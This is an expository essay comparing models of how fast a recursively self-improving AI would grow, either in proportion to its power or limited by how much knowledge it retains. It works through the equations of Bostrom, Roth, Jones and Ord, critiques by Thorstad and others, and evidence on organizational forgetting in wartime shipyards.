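# Does a Self-Improving AI Grow in Proportion to Its Power, or Only as Fast as It Can Retain Knowledge?

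## Two accounts of how fast a self-improving machine would grow

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build the next. This process might cause an intelligence explosion, which is a very fast, accelerating growth in capability. Opinions differ on how fast it would be. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long a machine might take to get from human level to far beyond it. The possible answers range from minutes to centuries, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*.

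The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good only implies that the process would repeat, with machine one building machine two, machine two building machine three, and so on, as Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of these feedback loops. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long attempt to quantify Good's claim, the AI theorist Eliezer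 Yudkowsky reprints Good's whole paragraph at the start and treats the claim as an open question about returns on investment.

Even if every step of Good's argument is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and builds a successor that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but none ever reaches 120. Ruling this out requires an extra premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis and regarded as the key issue. In the wording Yudkowsky quotes, a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If that holds, the gains don't shrink and the series has no ceiling. The speed of growth also depends on how long each machine takes to build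 the next, which the thesis doesn't specify.

The first of two accounts holds that a system's rate of improvement is proportional to its current power. A system twice as capable improves twice as fast, because it uses its own capability to improve itself. Yudkowsky argues that human advances in agriculture, science and computers have built on one another, but that humans could never use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. An AI could make such changes to itself, so he expects its growth curve to rise sharply above the human one.

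In the second account, a self-improving machine grows only as fast as it can retain knowledge, which means storing what it learns and still being able to use it later. A system that made brilliant discoveries every day but lost them every night would be no further on after a year, and making better discoveries would not help it much. On this view, growth depends on how much new knowledge the machine can add each month and whether it keeps what it already has.

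The first account has well-known defenders, but the second has no single champion, and some of its best illustrations come from people who were arguing for something else. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, compares cats with humans. A cat's brain learns throughout the animal's life, but what it learns is lost when the cat dies, so nothing accumulates and cats' brains have had little effect on the world. Humans pass skills on through language and writing, and their artefacts have grown steadily more complex. Yudkowsky's own point is that the human brain stayed the same throughout, and that a machine able to rewrite itself would not have that restriction.

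The entry on recursive self-improvement at LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of this debate, comes closer to describing a retention limit. It argues that human progress rests on inheriting knowledge and infrastructure from earlier generations, and that if people never learned to modify their brains, a new discovery would eventually require more knowledge than anyone could acquire in a lifetime. The entry offers this as a reason for wanting better brains, but it also describes progress stalling because people can't hold enough knowledge in their heads, even when that knowledge is recorded. Good's 1965 paper also discusses memory. Good has little doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would need some physical embodiment of both memory and meaning, but this is a requirement for building the machine and doesn't imply a limit on how fast it would improve.

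### Levels, rates and three shapes of growth

Both accounts connect what a system can do now (its level) to how fast that ability changes (its rate). The two are easy to confuse, but a weak system can be improving faster than a very capable one.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there, so his cumulative earnings grow in a straight line only very slightly steeper than before. If he put the interest into more bonds, and kept reinvesting the interest on those, his wealth would compound. To tell the two cases apart, we can give him an extra $10,000 and see whether it has a lasting effect on his earning power. It does if he habitually invests half of any windfall, but not if he buys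 the same small bond every year regardless.

The same test can be applied to technology in a thought experiment, by raising the level from outside and seeing whether the rate changes. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could use them but not study them. He guessed that little would change, with chips perhaps doubling in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. One commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design without heavy simulation, which old machines could not handle. Neither had figures from Intel, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

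Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the level, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. All three columns below start at a level of 100 and grow at an initial rate of 10 a year. In the hyperbolic column, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so it is 10 per cent a year at level 100 and 20 per cent at level 200.

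| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

After two years the three levels are 120, 122 and 125. These are too close to distinguish with a rough measurement of AI capability, so it is hard to infer the long-run pattern from a short record.

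Ord starts with one equation that covers all three columns of the table. The level A changes at a rate of kAʳ, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly the rate depends on the level. When r = 0, the level has no effect on the rate and growth is linear. When r = 1, the rate is directly proportional to the level, which is the simplest form of the first account, and growth is exponential. Any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth; the table uses r = 2. When r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, so feedback can exist but be too weak to sustain growth at a steady percentage.

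For a case with r above 1, Yudkowsky supposes that the chip engineers are simulated minds running on the processors they design, and that computing speed doubles after every eighteen months of their own working time. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. The full series adds up to three years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. Yudkowsky says this can't happen, since physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The usual claim is that a hyperbola might fit part of the path better than an exponential, before growth starts to follow some other pattern.

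"Improvement in proportion to power" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the unit of power. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess players use. But Elo is logarithmic, as Ord points out, and the same programs have improved exponentially when their strength is measured by the odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every eight years.

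### Two meanings of optimization power

The term that most often stands for power in this debate is "optimization power", and its two main users mean different things by it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures a system's power by the results it achieves. He ranks the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, counts those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divides by the total number of outcomes. This fraction is the chance of doing at least as well by picking an outcome at random. The base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal is the system's power in bits.

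Suppose a part has 1,024 possible designs. A system that finds the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which scores 10 bits because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. A system that finds only the fourth best scores 8 bits, because four designs are at least as good and 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256. Each extra bit halves the target, so the scale is logarithmic, like Elo. Going from 10 bits to 20 doubles the score but makes the target about a thousand times smaller, at 1 in 1,048,576. A machine that gained one bit a year would seem to improve slowly if measured in bits, but quickly if measured by the size of the target, which would halve every year.

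Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* objected to the measure at once. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued that the size of a target is not enough to show how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the slopes mislead. Another commenter noted that, if resources are ignored, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky's definitions partly address this second objection because they distinguish optimization power from intelligence, which is optimization power relative to the resources used. A person who loses their limbs has less optimization power, but if they still get their way, they must be very intelligent. This distinction does not seem to address Legg's objection, since two targets of equal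 size can still differ hugely in difficulty.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Legg's point survives that move, since two targets of equal size can still differ hugely in difficulty."]

Also, in practice, nobody can count the outcomes except in small, formal problems. Yudkowsky later conceded that the narrowness of a target does not correspond very directly to most of what history records.

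Bostrom defines optimization power as the quality-weighted effort put into making a system more intelligent, not as a property of the system's results. This effort comes from programmers at first, and later perhaps from the system itself. In his account, intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, his word for how hard the system is to improve. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, Benthall (2017) notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities.

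The chess computer Deep Blue exerted a great deal of optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense when it steered the board into winning positions against Garry Kasparov. But that work did not improve Deep Blue itself, so in Bostrom's sense the optimization power came from its programmers.

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explicitly assumes that intelligence is a type of optimization power, so the two share a unit. Under this assumption, a smarter system automatically puts more effort into improving itself, and it eventually contributes far more than the team working on it. Deep Blue is a reason to be careful with this modelling choice. Its skill at chess did not help it improve itself, because skill at a task feeds back only if the task is improving the system.

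### Which limit binds first

The two accounts are compatible. A system could make discoveries in proportion to its power but retain only some of them, and the slower process, discovery or retention, would then determine how fast it grows.

If the system in the exponential column, which finds improvements worth 10 per cent of its level each year, can retain at most 20 points' worth a year, its growth is unchanged for almost seven years. Once its level passes 200, it finds more than it can retain, and growth becomes linear. By year 30 the level is about 660, compared with about 2,000 without the cap. A cap of 5 points a year would limit growth from the first day.

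The result in that example depends on the fixed cap, and a defender of the first account would dispute that assumption. If the system can retain 10 per cent of its level each year, the cap rises as fast as the discoveries do and never limits growth. Writing raised the limit on what humans could retain in a similar way. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky expects that a fully self-improving AI would have no optimizing part that is itself protected from change. By that reasoning, the AI could redesign its memory too. Whether retention would keep up with discovery depends on what limits it, such as storage space, the speed of learning or the loss of old knowledge.

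Growth will eventually reach some limit. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. But knowing that a limit exists tells us very little, because a plateau just above human ability would have very different consequences from one a million times higher. The limit could also be on acquiring knowledge rather than retaining it. Benthall argues that a system trying to predict the world better would soon need faster hardware and better data, and that it can't get new data by rewriting its own code.

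The windfall test can help distinguish these limits. An experimenter would first make a system more capable without changing its memory, then improve its memory without changing its other abilities, and measure its rate of lasting improvement after each change. If only the improvement in memory raises that rate, retention is the limiting factor.

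## Models in which improvement depends on current power

We can calculate growth under the first account with Bostrom's equation, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power in Bostrom's sense, and R is recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of gain. While outsiders do all the work of improving the system, O does not depend on I, so there is no feedback. When the system does this work itself, O rises with I. If we make the simplest assumption, that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort, the growth curve depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

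### Constant, falling and rising recalcitrance

Suppose a system starts at level 1 and is improving by 3.85 per cent a month. If recalcitrance stays constant, its level I follows dI/dt = kI, where k is 0.0385. The percentage rate never changes, so the level grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months.

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, a system at level 2 supplies twice the effort and needs only half as much for each unit of gain, so it improves four times as fast as it did at level 1. The equation becomes dI/dt = kI², and its solution is I = 1/(1 − kt). The level goes to infinity at t = 1/k, or about 26 months, because the denominator reaches zero.

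If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the system at level 2 still supplies twice the effort, but each unit of gain requires twice as much. The two effects cancel, so the system adds 0.0385 every month and grows linearly.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 13 months | 23 months | 26 months |
| Constant | 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
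| Rises in proportion to I | 26 months | 19 years | about 2,160 years |

More generally, if recalcitrance varies as I^m, then dI/dt = kI^(1−m). Growth is exponential only when m is zero. It is hyperbolic if recalcitrance falls even slightly as I rises (m < 0), and slower than exponential if recalcitrance rises with I (m > 0).

In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. This happens sooner than 26 months because people outside the system are still helping to improve it. If their effort stays constant and the system's own effort starts out equal to it, growth starts at 7.7 per cent a month and the equation gives Bostrom's figures.

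Bostrom bases the 1/I term on the history of computing. He supposes that computing systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into improving them stayed roughly constant. Under constant effort, growth can be exponential only if the effort needed for each unit of gain is inversely proportional to current capacity, so recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. The arithmetic is right, but constant recalcitrance and exponentially growing effort would have produced the same record, so we can't tell which happened without knowing how much effort went in.

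Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since by one economic estimate a doubling of chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance rose, which is right if a unit of gain is one doubling. But at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three millionfold over that period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If a unit of gain is one more transistor, then, Bostrom's 1/I is not far wrong. Thorstad's case against 1/I therefore depends on his separate argument against counting transistors, which is that intelligence has grown far more slowly than the number of transistors.

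### Reasons to expect low or high recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6* summarizes Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance in future machines. One last insight might complete the software. A machine that had learned to read could quickly absorb the internet. A project could also grow many times larger by buying more hardware.

Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, found this case weak. She expects a project to use every easy source of improvement it can find before it reaches human level, leaving few for afterward. She asked why a machine that could read at enormous speed would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still fairly stupid. Language models did develop in roughly that order. Another participant suggested that systems below some threshold might be unable to use such resources at all, and would then gain them all at once, but admitted that the threshold itself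 would still need explaining. Grace also pointed out that we could say of any project that it is missing one last insight, and that large advances rarely happen that way.

The argument then depends on optimization power. Grace agrees that money and talent will flow into AI as it approaches human level. But projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world, and she found nothing quantitative in the chapter to show that an AI project would. She also tested whether extra funding speeds up progress, choosing renewable energy as the case before she knew what the data would show. Government funding jumped around 1980, after an oil crisis, yet several measures of progress hardly responded and some followed almost straight lines. This is only one technology, and research can take many years to produce results, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more effort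 quickly produces more growth.

Benthall thinks recalcitrance may well rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each of the rest. He also divides the task of prediction into four parts. A system can calculate more exactly until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. In the Bayesian framework he uses, it has no intelligent way to improve its starting beliefs, because it can learn only from data. It can gather better data, though how difficult this is depends on its surroundings. Benthall identifies limits but doesn't estimate how far below them a machine would be when it began to improve itself, so we can't infer from his analysis how much growth would come first. He says the argument is not decisive.

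One member of the reading group asked why Bostrom's equation should be a quotient. Bostrom first says only that growth is faster with more effort and slower with more recalcitrance. Grace's summary treats the quotient as true by definition, which is right if recalcitrance means effort per unit of gain. But recalcitrance then depends on more than the machine. Two hundred researchers rarely make twice the progress of one hundred, because they duplicate one another's work, so hiring the second hundred would raise the machine's recalcitrance even though the machine had not changed.

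In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation that represents the two effects separately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the equation as dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where A is technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how much researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

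If A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A also doubles the research labour. The equation becomes dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β), and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, for instance, the exponent is 1.25. Ideas are getting harder to find and researchers are duplicating work, but A still diverges because the labour force grows fast enough to outweigh both effects.

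### Research that adds and research that multiplies

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Roth proposed a toy model with two assumptions. Research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's current intelligence, I, and intelligence is some function f of all the research done so far, x. So dx/dt = I and I = f(x).

The simplest choice is f(x) = x, where each unit of research adds one unit of intelligence no matter how much came before. The system then improves at a rate equal to its current intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially. When Roth ran the model in discrete steps, intelligence doubled at every step, and after 1,000 steps its value had more than 300 digits.

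With diminishing returns, f(x) = x^a for some a below 1. Then dx/dt = x^a, so the stock of research eventually grows as t^(1/(1−a)). Intelligence is that stock raised to the power a, so it grows as t^(a/(1−a)), which is linear when a is one half. If f is a logarithm, intelligence barely grows. In Roth's run, it had not reached 17 after a million steps.

Roth concluded that an exponential intelligence explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. The formula supports that requirement, but growth slower than exponential can still be enormous. The table gives results from the continuous version of the model, with each system starting at level 1 and running for 1,000 units of time.

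| Exponent a | Intelligence grows as | Level at time 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | square root of t | 26 |
| 1/2 | t | 501 |
| 2/3 | t² | about 112,000 |
| 0.9 | t⁹ | about 10¹⁸ |
| 1 | exponential | about 10⁴³⁴ |

If the exponent a is 0.9, returns diminish and growth is only polynomial, but this offers little reassurance because the machine could still improve by a factor of a million trillion. If a is above 1, power in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

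Written in terms of intelligence alone, Roth's model is Bostrom's equation with recalcitrance proportional to I^(1/a−1). When a is one half, recalcitrance is proportional to I, which is the third case in the first table. Roth's model also includes no loss, so all the research the system has ever done stays in the stock x and still counts.

Roth had treated f(x) = x as the extreme case, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that it means each discovery adds only a fixed amount. Christiano thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for each clever trick to improve efficiency by about 10 per cent, so that later tricks add more than earlier ones. If every unit of research yields one such trick, f(x) = 1.1^x and dI/dt is proportional to I², which is the hyperbolic case. Roth accepted that gains of this kind would make strong feedback more plausible, and said he had not thought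 of them.

The reply leaves out the possibility that later tricks take more research to find. Suppose each trick improves the system by 10 per cent and takes 10 per cent more research than the one before. The two effects cancel, and f is again roughly proportional to x. If each trick takes 21 per cent more research than the last, f behaves like the square root of x, and intelligence grows linearly. If each takes only 5 per cent more, f grows almost as fast as x² and the model diverges. The kind of growth therefore depends on how fast the research needed for each trick rises, as well as on gains multiplying, and a few percentage points can change it.

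### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the underlying issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment," meaning how much further a system improves when it uses a gain in its thinking to work on its thinking again. He introduces it with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom emits neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1.

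Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The feedback would have been just as strong, but each round would have been much quicker. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy. He notes that an AI could look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium can't push a control rod back out.

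He then describes three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument is that many computing tasks need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so work w returns only log(w). A system that puts in 1,000 units gets back 6.908. If it adds that return to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and a third attempt improves on the second by less than a hundred-thousandth. Because each return replaces the last, this is even more pessimistic than Roth's logarithmic model, where the research from every round accumulates and intelligence never quite stops growing.

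In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and no single system would matter much compared with everyone else's work. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

Yudkowsky defends the "intelligence explosion", where k is well above 1, partly with evidence from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which he takes as a sign that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence only about recalcitrance. Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as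 brains improved, so the fossil record provides little evidence about what happens when a system designs its own improvements. Improvements that were easy for natural selection to find may also be hard for an engineer to find, or the reverse.

### The proportionality thesis and its critics

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that machines more intelligent than any human would lead to machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. This step relies on the proportionality thesis, which in its 2010 wording is about proportionate gains. If a system 10 per cent more intelligent can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent again, the levels run 100, 110, 121, 133. In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ leads to an increase of δ. If δ is an absolute amount, the levels run 100, 110, 120, 130. Both sequences grow without limit, the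 first exponentially and the second linearly.

Both sequences also count generations, not years. At 10 per cent growth per generation, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations. That is about 146 years if each generation takes two years, and about six years if each takes a month.

Chalmers names three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or intelligence might not correlate with the ability to design. He cites Alan Turing in support of the thesis. The difference between Turing and an average person is relatively small, he argues, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person has designed nothing of importance.

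Thorstad has two objections to the example. First, it comes from the start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Even if the thesis held then, it might not hold through a long series of improvements. Second, the example conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed what he did. If the example is instead about skill at design, it is hard to believe that Turing was only slightly better, since his results suggest he was far better. Both objections succeed against the example, but they leave the thesis open.

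Thorstad argues more broadly that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supported their growth assumptions. He thinks explosive growth, though not necessarily physically impossible, would be so unusual that we need strong evidence before expecting it, above all evidence that it would last. A famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had indeed been accelerating, but the population is now projected to level off at around 11 billion.

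He expects AI to slow down in similar ways. Research gets harder because the easiest discoveries are made first. The slowest part of a process also limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Finally, growth runs into shortages of energy and capital, and eventually the laws of physics.

Research gets harder partly because people struggle to maintain a large stock of knowledge. Thorstad thinks artificial agents excel at this, but he adds that it would not create more easy discoveries. If he is right on both points, the retention limit would be weaker for machines than for human researchers, but ideas would still become harder to find.

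In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, respond by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments behind it and escapes much of the criticism. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model. Jones's equation shows that growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas are getting harder to find, so diminishing returns alone cannot settle the dispute. This weakens Thorstad's case but does not overturn it, because diminishing returns are only one of his several reasons for doubt.

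A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* questioned its default assumption that twice the effective computing power means twice as many AI researchers. The reader pointed out that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not double the quality of its answers, and that every copy of an AI has the same ideas and training. The reply gave the example of a machine that could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava. The copies could work on different tasks and learn different things, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to accept less and less able people. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be worth nearly as much as their number suggests, but thought that a company made up only of Avas would share all her blind spots. This matters for every model in which effort is proportional to power, because if extra copies mostly repeat one another's work, the system's power can double without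 its useful effort doubling.

### The problem of scale

All these curves assume that we can put a number on intelligence. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked how we should compare two computers when one is much more powerful. We could correctly describe the more powerful one as twice as smart, because it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or as smarter by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

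The choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues against runaway exponential growth while allowing that AI may surpass humans. Without a scale, it is unclear what such a prediction rules out. The date when a machine first does a particular job does not depend on the scale.

The choice of measure also affects one of Thorstad's main pieces of evidence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. He asks defenders of an explosion to name a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement. The odds of winning are such a measure for chess and Go, because the survey used Elo ratings, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds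 of beating a fixed opponent. We can't decide between Elo and odds by looking at the games, and neither measures how good the program would be at research.

Some scales, though, are more useful than others for modelling self-improvement. Bostrom's equation includes the effort the system supplies, so we could measure the system directly by the research work it can do. Models based on Jones's equation come close to this by letting A stand for the efficiency of AI software. This makes the arithmetic meaningful, but Ord observes that such a model describes an explosion of labour and leaves out the possibility that later systems might think of things that no number of earlier ones could.

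A model's growth curve may look different depending on which quantity is plotted. The graphs in Roth's essay show the speed of research, but one reader suggested that the accumulated stock might be a better guide to what a system can do. When a is one third, intelligence grows as the square root of time, so its curve flattens, while the stock grows as t^1.5, so its curve keeps getting steeper.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

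In models of the form dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of using powers of A. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that growth never stalls. Growth is then faster than exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, eventually rises above every fixed level. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

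The equation dA/dt = A log A passes the first test and fails the second. The percentage rate is log A, which rises without limit, but the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A itself grows as a double exponential, which is explosive for practical purposes. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

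Ord gives an example of how such growth could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another's work. He grants that only a narrow range of functions behaves like this, and that a little duplicated work would take the model outside that range. But he finds that the range is much wider if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

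Rising growth rates therefore do not show that a curve will reach infinity in a finite time. If a system grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times better after a year but would not reach infinity at any finite time. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether a curve will diverge in this way, because the integral runs to infinity and faster growth in one part of the range can make up for slow growth in another.

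Divergence has an advantage over the other properties because it survives many changes of scale. If A goes to infinity as a certain date approaches, so does log A. Two people who disagree about whether to measure chess ability in Elo ratings or odds would therefore agree about whether it was going to infinity, even if they disagreed about whether it was growing exponentially. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses a similar idea to avoid arguments about measurement. It defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. According to the paper, a strong singularity implies that every other kind has happened too.

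That reasoning fails when one scale has a ceiling and the other does not. Ord's example is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The average time between its failures could go to infinity on some date, but its success rate would only reach 100 per cent, which is possible. He says much the same of the time horizon, which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses to measure how long a task an AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still be unable to learn as it worked.

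## Models and human records of knowledge that is lost

In most of the growth models described so far, a system keeps everything it learns. To drop that assumption, let K be the knowledge that a system has stored and can still use. K rises as the system learns and falls as it forgets, and the shape of its growth curve depends on how the rates of learning and forgetting change with K. The equations in the next few paragraphs use invented numbers to illustrate this.

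### Speed, capacity and loss

The fixed yearly cap in the earlier example limits how fast knowledge can be stored. If that speed is a constant s, then dK/dt = s, and knowledge K grows linearly.

A limit on capacity puts a ceiling on K instead. The system learns at whatever rate it can until its store is full, and then K stops rising. If K doubles every year, a store that is a thousandth full fills in about ten years, and a store twice as large would take only one year longer. But the ceiling limits the amount of knowledge, not its value, so a full system can still improve by replacing a poor method with a better one.

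If a system learns at a constant speed s and forgets a fixed fraction d of what it knows in each period, its knowledge K settles at s/d. For example, someone who learns 50 foreign words a month and forgets 5 per cent of their vocabulary each month will end up with 1,000 words, because at that point they forget as many words as they learn.

Knowledge does not plateau in this way if learning is proportional to knowledge, as in the simplest version of the first account. The system gains aK and loses dK, so dK/dt = (a − d)K, and knowledge still grows exponentially as long as a is larger than d. If a is 10 per cent a year and d is 4 per cent, K grows at 6 per cent a year and doubles in 11.6 years, compared with 6.9 years without losses.

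With diminishing returns, doubling what a system knows less than doubles what it learns. The system learns aK^p a year, where p is below 1, and loses dK. K stops growing when the two are equal, at K = (a/d)^(1/(1−p)). With a = 1, d = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this ceiling is 10 squared, or 100. At that level, the system learns 10 units a year (the square root of 100) and loses 10 (a tenth of 100). Halving the loss rate to 0.05 raises the ceiling to 400. The table shows the path to each ceiling for a system that starts with K = 1.

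| Year | No loss | 5% lost a year | 10% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| 20 | 121 | 72 | 45 |
| 50 | 676 | 212 | 86 |
| 100 | 2,601 | 340 | 99 |
| Long run | no limit | 400 | 100 |

So growth in this model has a ceiling only when knowledge is lost and returns diminish. With loss alone, growth can still be exponential, while diminishing returns alone slow growth without stopping it. Even with both, the ceiling may be too high to matter. If p is 0.9 instead of 0.5, K can reach 10 billion, and halving the loss rate raises that limit about a thousandfold.

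If returns increase (p above 1), loss means that knowledge grows only if it starts above a minimum size. Suppose a system with knowledge K learns 0.01K² a year and forgets 0.1K. If K starts at 9, the system forgets more than it learns, and K shrinks towards zero. If K starts at 11, the system learns slightly more than it forgets, the gap widens, and K reaches infinity in the equation after 24 years. Poor retention could therefore prevent an explosion from starting, but would do little to stop one that was well under way.

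### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Economists have estimated d for whole organizations from the labour needed to build each successive ship or aircraft. The engineer T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that the labour and materials needed to build an aircraft fell steadily as a factory built more of them, and engineers came to expect a drop of about 20 per cent with each doubling of total output. This "learning curve" weights an aircraft built ten years ago the same as one built last month, so it assumes perfect retention.

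Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) dropped that assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*. Their model subtracts a fixed fraction of a producer's experience each month and then adds the latest output, much like the vocabulary example. They used data from American shipyards in the Second World War and concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, puts their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25 per cent a month, in a passage quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, between 3 and 14 per cent of a yard's experience would survive a year without production.

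Later work on the same shipyards found much less forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships, and wrote that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

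Some of the apparent learning may also have had other causes. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), Thompson showed that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, equipment per worker also rose and quality fell, measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. Output per worker is therefore a poor measure of K unless we know what else changed.

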